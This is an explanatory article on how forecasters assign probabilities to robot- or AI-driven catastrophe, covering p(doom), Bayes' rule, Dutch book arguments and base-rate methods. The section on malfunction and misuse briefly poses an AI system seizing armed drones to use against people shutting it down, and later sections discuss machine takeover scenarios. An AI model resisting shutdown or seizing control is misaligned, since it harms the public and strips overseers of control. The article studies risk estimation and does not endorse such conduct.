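# Probability estimates for robot-driven catastrophe, and the objections of those who reject Bayesian reasoning about it

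## What counts as a robot-driven catastrophe, and what a probability of one could mean

A robot-driven catastrophe is the killing of people on a vast scale by machines that act in the physical world with little or no human control. The machines might malfunction, people might misuse them, or an artificial intelligence (AI) system might direct them. No such catastrophe has happened, but forecasters, AI researchers and company executives publish probabilities for one. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), these numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026, after an AI researcher's resignation post drew over 110 million views.

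Few of the estimates concern robots alone. Most cover harm from AI by any route, including robots, engineered disease and attacks on computer networks. So a figure of 10% means little until the reader knows which event it refers to and which causes it covers. It is harder to say what a probability could mean when the event has no precedent. People who have thought hard about probability disagree on this, and some think the figures are meaningless.

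### From dozens of deaths to extinction

Attacks that would kill dozens of people are at the small end of the range. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast the answers to posted questions, a user named Wombat set the threshold at 50 deaths by 2035 in *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict*. Metaculus users have put the chance of such an attack well above one half. The word "slaughterbots" comes from a 2017 short film about small drones that find and kill people on their own. They belong to the wider class of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* defines in the usual way, as weapons that can search for and engage targets without a human operator. A drone that a soldier steers by video link does not qualify, regardless of how many people it kills.

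Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters with a strong record in forecasting competitions, used a very different threshold. The group estimated the chance that each of sixteen kinds of calamity would directly kill more than a million people in a single year of the next ten. For comparison, the forecasters noted that the war in Ukraine had killed about 200,000 people in two years and that the Rwandan genocide of 1994 killed about 800,000, so neither would meet the threshold.

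Some researchers count events as catastrophes even if they kill no one. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of AI risks set the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

A still larger catastrophe would be the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which today means over 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) for both this event and a much smaller one, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave the smaller event a 62% chance of happening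 by 2050. The median expert estimate for the larger event was 5% by the same year, even assuming rapid AI progress.

Even extinction needs a definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe runs down, so the concern is premature extinction. She also doubts that the survival of *Homo sapiens* as a species is the right thing to track. If humans evolve into something else, or if machines that are just as intelligent and just as capable of feeling replace them, the species ends without the loss that makes extinction so terrible. Two people could therefore expect the same robot takeover but disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe, because only one of them thinks the robots would have feelings.

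Existential catastrophes include extinction and any other permanent loss of most of what humanity could achieve. One of Greaves's examples is a world dictatorship that uses AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, which would count even if nobody died. Her preferred definitions refer to the loss of "a large fraction" of the future's expected value, and she allows that "large" might mean 90% or 50%. The forum post *Taboo P(doom)* points out the same vagueness. A plague that left civilization forever unable to regain today's technology would curtail humanity's long-term potential, but on a literal reading, so would a future in which humans got the whole galaxy and something else got the rest of the reachable universe.

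Mass death is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. If drones killed two million people in a war, that would be a robot-driven catastrophe, but humanity could recover from it. A permanent machine takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if no robot killed anyone.

### Malfunction, misuse and machines with aims of their own

A swarm of armed drones could kill people for different reasons. A faulty sensor might identify a column of buses as tanks, causing the swarm to destroy the buses. An armed group might deliberately release the swarm over a crowd, with every drone working perfectly. Or an AI system might get control of the swarm and use it against the people who are trying to shut the system down. The death toll could be the same in each case, but a forecaster would need to look at equipment failures in the first, the plans of armed groups in the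 second, and how AI systems acquire their aims in the third.

Researchers call that last case misalignment. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) separate it from misuse and add systemic risks, in which many systems and institutions together produce harm that no single actor intended. They warn that most real cases will mix the categories. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reduces the worry to two broad paths, in which humans either weaponize AI or lose control of it. Plain malfunction doesn't fit either path very well.

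A few forecasting questions isolate one cause. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers only malfunctions that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A draft Metaculus question, *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously, cause at least …*, covers only deaths from a rogue system, at thresholds from 100 to a million. Most estimates combine the causes. When members of the Forecasting Research Institute panel explained what they had in mind for the 50-death event, they most often named errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponization. Only some of these involve robots in the ordinary sense.

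The categories also overlap. Under Samotsvety's rules, if an AI system invented a biological weapon and an army used it in a third world war, the deaths would count in the AI, biological weapons and world war rows. Adding up the rows would count the same deaths three times. MIT Sloan reports that the MIT researchers gave a similar warning that the probabilities of their 24 risks are not independent and should not be combined into one overall figure.

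A forecasting question with a higher death threshold can still get a higher probability if it covers more causes. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares two questions, one about a disaster that kills 100,000 people and one about a disaster that kills a million. Forecasters gave the million-death question the higher probability. This is probably because it also covered misuse, use in war and economic damage, so a disaster could qualify without killing anyone.

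### P(doom)

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write it, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and its errors. Tyler, a skeptic, wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suspected that frightening people was good marketing. The term stayed a half-joke among forum regulars and AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and senior scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton began to warn the public.

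P(doom) has never had a single definition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) explains it as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. A year later, Axios described "doom" as a catch-all for several paths, including people using AI as a weapon. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of the things a speaker may mean, such as that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks), or shortly after superintelligence.

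The last two are conditional probabilities. Someone who gives 40% to the arrival of superintelligence, 25% to extinction if it arrives, and 0% to extinction otherwise can truthfully quote either 25%, the conditional probability of extinction, or 10%, the overall probability. *Taboo P(doom)* points out that some listeners hear the probability that a bad outcome will happen, while others hear the probability that it is already inevitable.

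Estimates from two people at the AI company Anthropic differ in how precisely they define the outcome. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", without specifying an event or a deadline. Axios adds that inside an AI laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Most people take it as a literal risk, as they would if an airline gave them the figure.

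### Frequency, tendency and belief

Suppose a car maker puts the chance that one of its robot arms injures a worker in a given year at 1 in 500. The most familiar interpretation is a long-run frequency. The company has run 2,000 similar arms for five years, which makes 10,000 arm-years, and has recorded 20 injuries in a log that anyone can check.

The number could also describe a physical tendency, which philosophers call a propensity. This particular arm, with its worn brake and sticking safety gate, has some tendency to hit people. It has that tendency now, even if the company scraps it tonight. Engineers can study the tendency by testing the arm. Karl Popper, whose followers account for much of the opposition to Bayesian forecasting, favored this reading of probability.

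Or the number may express a degree of belief, called a credence. An inspector who has never seen the log might be 1% confident that the arm will hurt someone this year. Roughly, that means she would regard odds of 99 to 1 against an injury as fair.

Unlike the injury, a machine takeover has no log of past cases. The years since 1961, when the first industrial robot entered use, don't count as repeated trials that ended without a takeover, because a machine that lifted hot metal castings had no means of taking over anything.

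A tendency toward takeover may well exist, but the idea raises difficult philosophical questions. Greaves recalls President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". She suggests that good theories of political systems might recognize a real chance of that sort, independent of what anyone believed at the time. It is unclear which theory should set the figure. If fundamental physics is deterministic, the chance of whatever actually happens was always 1 at that level, while psychology and social science may each yield a different figure. Nor can anyone repeat the crisis to measure how often it would lead to war.

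Nearly all published probabilities of catastrophe are credences, or degrees of belief. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* compares them with a bet on a match between teams that have never played each other. A person who gives team A a 20% chance may be willing to bet at 4 to 1 odds against it, even with no past results to count. The comparison is fair, although nobody could collect on a bet that humans will die out. Such credences are also unstable. One Samotsvety forecaster admitted that his estimate on the AI question swung between 0.2% and 20%, and wondered whether to poll himself and average the results.

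Greaves distinguishes a person's actual credence, rational or not, from evidential probability, which is how far a body of evidence supports a claim. If "10%" only reports a state of mind, a change of mood could raise it to 30%, and the new report would be as truthful as the old one. If it is a claim about the evidence, it can be wrong, though people may find it hard to work out the right figure. Two forecasters who share all their evidence but answer 1% and 40% cannot then both be correct if the evidence permits only one answer. Philosophers also dispute whether it does.

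### Bayes' rule and a factory alarm

Bayesians hold that credences should obey the laws of probability and that new evidence should move them by a fixed rule. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is someone's credence in a claim before considering a given piece of evidence, and the posterior is their credence afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

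Suppose a robot arm has an alarm that warns when its brake is failing. The brake is failing on 1 day in 100, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. The alarm rings on 95% of the days when the brake is failing and on 5% of the days when it is sound, so the likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 5, or 19. If the alarm rings, the posterior odds that the brake is failing are 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%.

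When the alarm rings, the probability that the brake is failing is about 16%, though many people expect something close to 95%. In 10,000 days, the brake is failing on 100, and the alarm rings on 95 of them. It also rings on 495 of the other 9,900 days, so only 95 of the 590 alarms are real.

Suppose a technician then checks with a second, equally reliable instrument, and it also indicates a failing brake. Multiplying by 19 again gives odds of 361 to 99, or about 78%. This calculation is valid only if the two instruments err independently. If dust on a shared sensor sets off both, the second reading adds little.

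The prior here is a base rate, meaning how often the event occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases to which someone compares the new one. The reference class could be all brakes of this model, or only those that have spent five years in a damp factory, where the rate might be 1 in 10. The first alarm alone raises the probability to 68% with a prior of 1 in 10, but to less than 2% with a prior of 1 in 1,000. Engineers who agree about the alarm can therefore disagree about whether to stop the line because they chose different reference classes.

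The same thing happens with real hazards. Samotsvety counted four natural pandemics in the past hundred years, which gives a 33.5% chance per decade. The 1918 influenza falls just outside that window, and extending it to include that pandemic gives about 38%. The forecasters settled on 22% after weighing better medicine against, among other things, a public that may refuse restrictions next time. For volcanoes, two ways of using the historical record gave estimates that differed by a factor of 5 to 35. For AI, there was no record of million-death years to count, and individual estimates ranged from 1% to 40%.

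One of the forecasters wrote that "Bayesianism breaks down when your categories are imperfect", in a comment on the row for calamities that nobody had thought to list. Bayes' rule shifts credence among the possibilities a person has considered, and it doesn't help with the ones she has missed.

People respond to this situation in three main ways. Those who give numbers think a rough credence is worth having because others can compare, criticize and revise it. Those who reject Bayesian reasoning, many of them followers of Popper, hold that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, and that assigning a probability to a future takeover adds nothing to it. Others use Bayes' rule for brake failures and pandemics but think nobody has grounds for the prior or the likelihood ratio it would need for a takeover, so even careful arithmetic can't justify the result.

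## The case for putting a number on an event that has never happened

Writers who defend numbers for unprecedented events often start from ordinary speech. Few people object when an engineer calls a robot takeover "unlikely". The blogger Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, argues that anyone who accepts the word should accept a number too. He imagines that space agencies hire experts to find out whether people can land on Mars by 2050. Without building a mathematical model, the experts report that a landing is very unlikely, because the rockets have serious flaws and better ones would take decades to invent. But a landing on Pluto by 2050 is also very unlikely, and so is a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, which would require new physics. The experts could invent a phrase for each degree of unlikelihood, but they would then have to make sure everyone understood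 the phrases in the same way. It is easier to say "about 5%", especially to an agency that would plan differently at 5% and at 25%.

People read phrases about likelihood very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states was a "serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, and was surprised to learn that readers at the State Department had understood the odds to be much lower. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20 in favor. This was one episode in one office, but it shows that even professionals who agree on a phrase can mean very different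 odds by it.

Alexander argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows, in reply to the common complaint that percentages imply knowledge nobody has. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way. He points out that plain words work the same way. He would answer "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of studies have examined, or whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has proposed. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the answer can ask.

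The two coins call for different reactions to new evidence. Suppose the suspect coin lands on its favored side 90% of the time, and each side is equally likely to be the favored one. After a single toss that comes up heads, the chance of heads on the next toss rises from 50% to 82%, while for the fair coin it stays at 50%. A forecaster's 10% for a machine takeover could resemble either coin, and no one can tell from the figure alone whether next month's news should move it to 11% or to 40%.

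### Every event is unique under some description

Some critics accept probabilities for dice and life insurance but refuse them for something that will happen once or never. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who did much to develop the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, thought this distinction was confused. In *Probabilism* (1989), the English translation of an essay from 1931, he asks whether the deaths of two men, Tizio and Caio, are trials of the same phenomenon. Both are deaths of a person, but Tizio is also a lawyer, an Italian and forty years old, and Caio may be none of these. Anyone who wants to count frequencies has to pick a class first, and people pick classes because they are useful. If the description is detailed enough, each death happens only once. So an insurer who prices insurance on Tizio's life is already using a probability for a unique event.

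De Finetti also thought that the long-run frequency was often the wrong thing to know. In *On the Probability Concept* (1933), he imagines a country where infant mortality keeps falling toward zero. The frequency in the infinitely long run is then zero, but an insurance company still has to pay for the infants who die this year. He also argues that the founders of a new business will budget for the conditions they think plausible, and that nobody would tell them not to, even if no earlier business had faced those conditions.

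So repeatable and unrepeatable events differ only in degree, but the difference is large. The insurer can compare death rates among lawyers, Italians and forty-year-olds, and she will find out within a few years if her prices were too low. People can also propose classes of comparable events for a machine takeover, such as new technologies or conflicts between unequal powers, but nobody will have a few years of claims to correct the estimate with.

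### Bets that lose whatever happens

De Finetti and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey independently gave the same argument for why credences should obey the laws of probability, even if they are only degrees of belief. Someone whose credences break these laws, they argued, will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. Philosophers now call this the Dutch book argument, where a "book" is a set of bets.

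Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.1 that robots will kill more than a million people before 2040, and a credence of 0.8 that they won't. She will then buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens for 10 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't for 80 cents. If a rival buys both tickets from her for 90 cents, she must pay out $1 on one of them, so she loses 10 cents whatever happens. If her second credence were 0.95 instead, the rival could sell her both tickets for $1.05, and she would lose 5 cents. She can avoid a guaranteed loss only if her two credences add up to 1.

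De Finetti gave the example of a contest that one side could win, draw or lose. If someone prices the three results at 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30, a rival can pay 90 lire to bet on all three and be sure of getting 100 back. From cases like this he derived the addition rule, by which the probability that one of several incompatible events will happen is the sum of their separate probabilities.

A longer set of bets gives the rule for conditional probabilities, which many published estimates of catastrophe rely on. Suppose the forecaster gives a 40% chance that an AI system will get control of a large fleet of armed drones before 2040, and a 25% chance that a million people will die if it does. Her credence that both things will happen should be 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%. But she says 5%. The rival now proposes three trades at her own prices:

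- She buys, for 25 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the system gets control and the deaths follow. She gets her money back if it never gets control.
- She sells, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if both things happen.
- She sells, for 15 cents, a ticket that pays 25 cents if the system never gets control. This looks fair to her because she thinks that outcome is 60% likely.

She has paid 25 cents and received 20, and she ends up 5 cents poorer whatever happens. If the system gets control and the deaths follow, she collects $1 and pays out $1. If it gets control but the deaths don't follow, none of the tickets pays. If it never gets control, she gets 25 cents back and owes the rival 25 cents.

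The examples use money only to expose a contradiction. In the first, the two tickets together are worth exactly one dollar, but the forecaster's credences commit her to valuing them at 90 cents, which is a mistake even if she never gambles.

Coherence rules out some combinations of credences, but it doesn't favor any particular number. A person with credences of 0.0001 in catastrophe and 0.9999 in no catastrophe is coherent, and so is a person with 0.99 and 0.01. De Finetti accepted this. He described a numerologist who gives a 9/10 chance that 7 will come up in a lottery draw and an 8/10 chance that 39 will. Coherence requires only that the numerologist give at least 7/10 to both coming up, since the chance that at least one doesn't is at most 1/10 plus 2/10. De Finetti thought the man was ludicrous, but compared him to someone who says that castor oil is the most delicious drink in the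 world, and wondered what it would mean to call such a person wrong. He wrote of anyone who gives a probability for a particular event that "no experience can prove him right, or wrong".

De Finetti later put this view in capitals, as *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* recounts: "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes Dawid and Galavotti, who thought the slogan made his whole approach look arbitrary, and who named physicists and forensic scientists among those who suspect that "anything goes". The suspicion is reasonable for a reader who wants to know whether 1% or 40% is closer to the truth about AI, since she can't use the Dutch book argument to choose between them.

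The argument also assumes that the forecaster has a single price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket. De Finetti built this into his setup, but real people often have a gap between their buying and selling prices. Suppose she would pay at most 2 cents for the catastrophe ticket and would want at least 30 cents to sell it, while her limits for the opposite ticket are 70 cents and 98 cents. A rival would have to pay her $1.28 to buy both tickets, which together return exactly $1, and would get only 72 cents for selling her both. She therefore avoids a sure loss without having a single probability to report.

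Even a single price may not measure belief alone. Nau (2001) notes in *De Finetti was Right* that the rate at which someone bets can also depend on how much money would be worth to her if the event happened. A forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, and thinks a dollar would be worth twice as much to her after it, should be willing to pay about 18 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens.

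### What a refusal to pay implies

Ramsey thought that people are betting all the time. Someone who goes to the station is betting that the train will run, and if she doubted it enough she would stay at home. On this view, people's actions reveal something about how likely they think an event is, even if they refuse to state a probability.

Suppose a government can spend $1 million on a shutdown system for its armed drones, and the system is certain to prevent an accident that would cost $1 billion. Suppose also that the government is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a gamble at its average payoff. Then it should buy the system if

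probability of the accident × $1 billion > $1 million

which is to say, if the probability is above 0.1%. A minister who turns the system down because "nobody can know the odds" is acting as if the probability is below 0.1%.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a more general version of this argument in *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs*. He thinks rough estimates are better than none, and that people who refuse to quantify something often end up counting it as zero, which he calls "Ostrich Thinking". His main example is a charity that reduces the suffering of farmed shrimp, so he is mostly concerned with comparing different goods, and only indirectly with the odds of disaster. Still, a safety budget that leaves out a risk because nobody can measure it gives that risk no weight.

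How much a refusal reveals depends on the assumptions, though. If the shutdown system has only some chance of working, the threshold becomes

cost ÷ (loss × chance that the system works)

If the system has a 10% chance of working, the threshold is 1%. If it has a 1% chance, the threshold is 10%, and the minister can reasonably decline even if she thinks the accident is 5% likely. The threshold also depends on her attitude to risk. If losing $1 billion would be three times as bad as its dollar value suggests, the threshold for a perfect system falls to about 0.03%. She may also have found a better use for the million, so we can infer very little from her refusal about how likely she thinks the accident is.

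Refusing to buy a system gives, at best, an upper limit on the probability a buyer is assuming, and buying one gives a lower limit. If the minister would buy a perfect system for $1 million but not for $5 million, on the original assumptions she is treating the probability as between 0.1% and 0.5%. That range is useful to know, but it describes her behavior, and she could be badly wrong about the risk from the drones.

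One of Chappell's readers complained that many quantified analyses are just gut feelings with numbers attached. Someone replied that the numbers at least make the gut feelings easier to criticize. Another reader objected that Chappell had left out the option of suspending judgment about the overall consequences and deciding on other grounds. Coherence theorems don't forbid this. For example, an engineer might fit an emergency stop to a robot arm because her professional code requires it, without any view about how often the arm will hit someone.

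In the discussion, Chappell agreed that there can be practical reasons to worry about too much quantification. He was arguing against the claim that some things can't be quantified even in principle. So his argument is good against an official who does nothing about a risk because she can't measure it, but much weaker against one who takes precautions without measuring it.

### How confident is "one in a million"?

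Other people will give a number but think a tiny one is safe. In 2015, an online calculator asked users how likely it was that dangerous superintelligence would arrive within a century. The lowest option was 0.01%, and some people complained that they wanted one in a million or less. Alexander responded that one in a million is a very confident claim, because someone who makes it should expect to be wrong only about once in a million such claims. At 25 predictions to a page, a million predictions about the next century of technology would fill roughly 27 books as long as *War and Peace*, with one mistake among them. In the trivia experiments he cited, people who claimed this much certainty were wrong about 5% of the time.

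He also pointed out that anyone who gives an outcome a tiny probability must give every route to it a probability at least as small, including routes they have never considered. Suppose there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce people far cleverer than anyone alive, and a 1% chance that such people would build human-level AI this century. That route alone has a probability of one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the one in a million that a skeptic might give for human-level AI this century by any route.

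A probability of one in a million is sometimes right. A lottery player can be that sure she will lose, because she knows how many tickets there are and how the draw works. Very specific stories about the future are also nearly always false, and a person could deny a great many of them without making a mistake. People who give very low numbers for a machine takeover tend to picture one such elaborate story. Alexander's argument works best against them if a takeover is instead a broad outcome that many different events could bring about. Even then, the argument gives no reason to prefer 10% to one in a thousand.

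Alexander says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50%. Most people think 50% is absurd, and he takes this to show that they know quite a lot. They know, for instance, that the world has gone for eons without being destroyed and that most technologies don't threaten it. They also know that AI is more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts, so they can't treat it as a typical technology. They arrive at their number by weighing all this.

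The 50% starting point is hard to defend. In his coin examples, Alexander describes an unknown process with two groups of outcomes, which he has labeled "heads" and "tails" without revealing which is which. The hidden labels make the two sides symmetrical, and destruction and survival have no such symmetry. A person who divided the future into destruction, permanent rule by machines, and everything else could start at one third by the same reasoning. But Alexander's main point doesn't depend on the 50%, since nobody is completely ignorant about AI.

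### What would make one number better than another

De Finetti leaves the choice of number to the individual. Alexander thinks some numbers are better than others, citing a forecast from Samotsvety that Joe Biden has a 17% chance of being impeached. He says that events the group rates at 17% happen about 17% of the time, and that other good forecasters would give a similar figure. He adds that the figure would rise or fall sensibly with the news, and that an oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who picked a number at random. If someone insists that it still isn't a real probability, Alexander is willing to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. He offers shmrobabilities of 66% for a landing on Mars before 2050 and 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100.

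Alexander's case is weakest where it moves from impeachment to extinction. The 17% is credible because it rests on a long record of resolved questions, and no such record exists for the destruction of humanity. Good forecasters also disagree about AI, with estimates from Samotsvety's own members ranging from 1% to 40%. Alexander concedes that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics, but he thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

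Followers of Popper reject even that. In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024), an episode of their podcast *Increments*, Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani answer each of Alexander's five arguments. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani proposes choosing the course of action that best survives criticism.

One complaint from critics is that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. Alexander replies that a probability is the result of reasoning. He thinks reporting that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance of catastrophe is like reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. Such a report points readers to the arguments that persuaded an informed person, and anyone who wants those arguments should read them. Climatologists' opinion carries so much weight partly because they agree with each other, so the comparison makes Bengio's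 estimate seem stronger than it is. But the comparison does explain why a number can be worth hearing before anyone has checked it, and why a critic who wants to dispute Bengio's figure has to look at how he reached it.

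## Estimates built from past cases and from chains of conditions

People estimate the probability of catastrophe in two main ways. Some count past cases and assume the future will resemble them. Others break the catastrophe into steps, judge how likely each step is, and multiply those probabilities. Forecasting groups pool estimates from many people who have used either method. Counting works very well for some disasters, and asteroid impact is probably the best example.

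### From small asteroids to large ones

Astronomers can estimate roughly how often an asteroid a kilometer wide hits the Earth, even though nobody has seen it happen. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the asteroids that pass near the Earth, puts the average gap between such impacts at 570,000 to 660,000 years. If the rate is steady, the chance of one in any decade is about 1 in 60,000.

Astronomers can check their models against small impacts, which are common enough to count. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026) uses 14 objects at least about 7.5 meters across to estimate a rate of one impact every two years, give or take about a quarter. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) found that the energies of recorded fireballs follow a power law over about three orders of magnitude, although with a lot of uncertainty. Under a power law, impacts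 become rarer by the same factor each time the energy increases tenfold. Astronomers can also count asteroids through telescopes and use the laws of motion to calculate how many will hit.

The two methods give somewhat different estimates. For asteroids over 10 meters wide, fireball records point to an impact about every 10 years, while *NEOMOD 2* (2023) gave 17 years and *NEOMOD 3* gives about 40. Small asteroids keep arriving, so astronomers should eventually find out which figure is closest.

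According to *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), the asteroids not yet found are probably "known unknowns" on orbits much like those of the asteroids already found. None of the known asteroids has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth, and excluding them would cut the calculated risk by 38% to 55%.

Even here, scientists have made errors by extrapolating too far from the record. Published estimates of how often asteroids more than 10 kilometers wide hit the Earth differed by a factor of about ten. *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids* (2017) traces part of the gap to researchers who extrapolated from the rate for asteroids about 1 kilometer wide, assuming that large and small asteroids have the same mix of orbits. Their orbits differ because the large ones reach the Earth's neighborhood by different routes. Earlier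 work had suggested about seven such impacts per billion years, but the 2017 model gives 0.8.

To do the same for robots, a forecaster would need a record of small robot disasters, which exists, and a rule that connects them to large ones.

### Deaths at work

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) searched federal records of fatal workplace injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and confirmed 41 deaths. The number hardly changed over time, with 7 in the first six years and between 7 and 9 in each five-year period after that. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the deaths, and in 24 someone was doing maintenance on the robot. In a typical earlier case, which investigators examined in 1984, a worker entered the enclosure of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power and was struck by the arm.

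These figures are enough to predict more such deaths. Forty-one deaths in 26 years is about 1.6 a year, so if the deaths are independent and the rate holds, there is a 79% chance of at least one in any given year. Even this simple count depends on the definition of a robot, and Layne notes that there is no unambiguous one. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* gives an earlier count, from the same federal institute that Layne worked for, of 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015. That is about 50% more deaths in fewer years.

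Injuries may even be falling. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims and found that their number fell by 51% over the period. Meanwhile, companies around the world were installing far more robots each year than they had in the 1990s.

None of this helps much in estimating the chance of mass death. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can crush the person next to it, but it couldn't threaten the next town however badly it malfunctioned. We know of no rule, like the power law for fireballs, for extrapolating from the frequency of such accidents to the chance that an AI system turns armed machines on a population. The causes differ far more than they did for the largest asteroids, so injuries in Ohio could fall to zero without changing the chance of a takeover.

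### Sixty-five years without a disaster

When an event has never happened, a forecaster can still count the years without it. Suppose people have used robots for 65 years and no robot accident has killed a hundred people at once. What is the chance of such an accident in the next ten years?

The usual method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown probability of disaster. The forecaster needs a prior over that unknown probability, and statisticians often pick one from a family called beta distributions. Each has two settings, *a* and *b*, which act roughly like imaginary evidence. It is as if she had already seen *a* disasters and *b* safe years before looking at the record. After *n* real years without a disaster, the chance of one next year is

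a ÷ (a + b + n)

To get the chance of at least one disaster in the next ten years, she multiplies the chances of getting safely through each year and subtracts the result from 1:

1 − [(b + n) ÷ (a + b + n)] × [(b + n + 1) ÷ (a + b + n + 1)] × … × [(b + n + 9) ÷ (a + b + n + 9)]

A uniform prior treats every value of the unknown probability as equally plausible, which makes *a* and *b* both 1. The fractions are then 66/67, 67/68 and so on up to 75/76. Their product is 66/76, so the chance of a disaster is 10/76, or about 13%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone who wants to assume little, sets both *a* and *b* at one half. A forecaster who thinks such disasters are probably very rare might set *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 1.

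| Prior | Chance next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1.5% | 13.2% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.76% | 6.9% |
| Beta(0.1, 1) | 0.15% | 1.4% |

All three forecasters use the same record, but the highest answer is more than nine times the lowest. The answers are almost proportional to *a*, which each forecaster chose before looking at any evidence, and only a disaster would change *a*. If one of the 65 years had included a disaster, the three chances for next year would be 3.0%, 2.3% and 1.7%, close enough that few people would argue about them.

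For a machine takeover, the number of safe years so far is itself unclear, since the years of the early factory robots don't count as trials. With a uniform prior, counting only the last five years gives a 62.5% chance of a takeover in the next ten, and counting none gives 91%. Hardly anyone believes either figure, which suggests that the uniform prior describes ignorance about takeovers poorly. The method also assumes that the danger stays the same from year to year, but robots and their software keep changing.

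### Choosing what to compare AI with

Forecasters can also use past events that resemble the arrival of advanced AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several such reference classes and worked out what each implies about the chance that AI more capable than humans will cause human extinction by 2070. His priors range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. They cover extinction with or without robots, and he calls the exercise rough.

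His most important class is the arrival of newly intelligent species. About half of the species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans reached them. If advanced AI is to us as we were to mammoths, the prior is about 50%. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. Averaging the same extinctions over all eight species gives about 6%, and averaging them over some 450 species of primate gives about 0.1%. Choosing between these figures requires deciding whether advanced AI will be more like a human or more like a typical new primate, and that decision already answers much of the original question. This is the reference class problem. Tizio's insurer faced it too, but she could learn from her claims.

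Other classes give very different results. Over fifty years, Freitas-Groff's weighted average is 6.7% for newly intelligent species, 2.3% for serious defects in products such as cars and drugs, and 0.005% for known extinction threats such as asteroids and biological warfare.

He also looked at past inventions that people might reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did, so he used the Jeffreys prior, which gives the next invention a 1 ÷ (2 + 2*n*) chance of doing so after *n* harmless ones. One of his figures, 4.5% within ten years of the invention, corresponds to ten harmless categories of invention. Ten is a very short record, since humanity would have had a 1 in 100 chance of surviving them all even if each had carried a 37% chance of extinction. The record is also subject to a selection effect, because nobody could have compiled it if humanity had died out.

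For current AI systems, Freitas-Groff tried something closer to the asteroid method. He fitted a curve to the harm from recorded AI incidents and extended it to an incident that kills eight billion people. By the most reasonable count, fewer than ten incidents had killed anyone. The results made little sense, with a single year of AI incidents coming out as more likely to kill everyone than all the AI companies since 1982 combined. He calls this a fluke of the fit and urges great skepticism.

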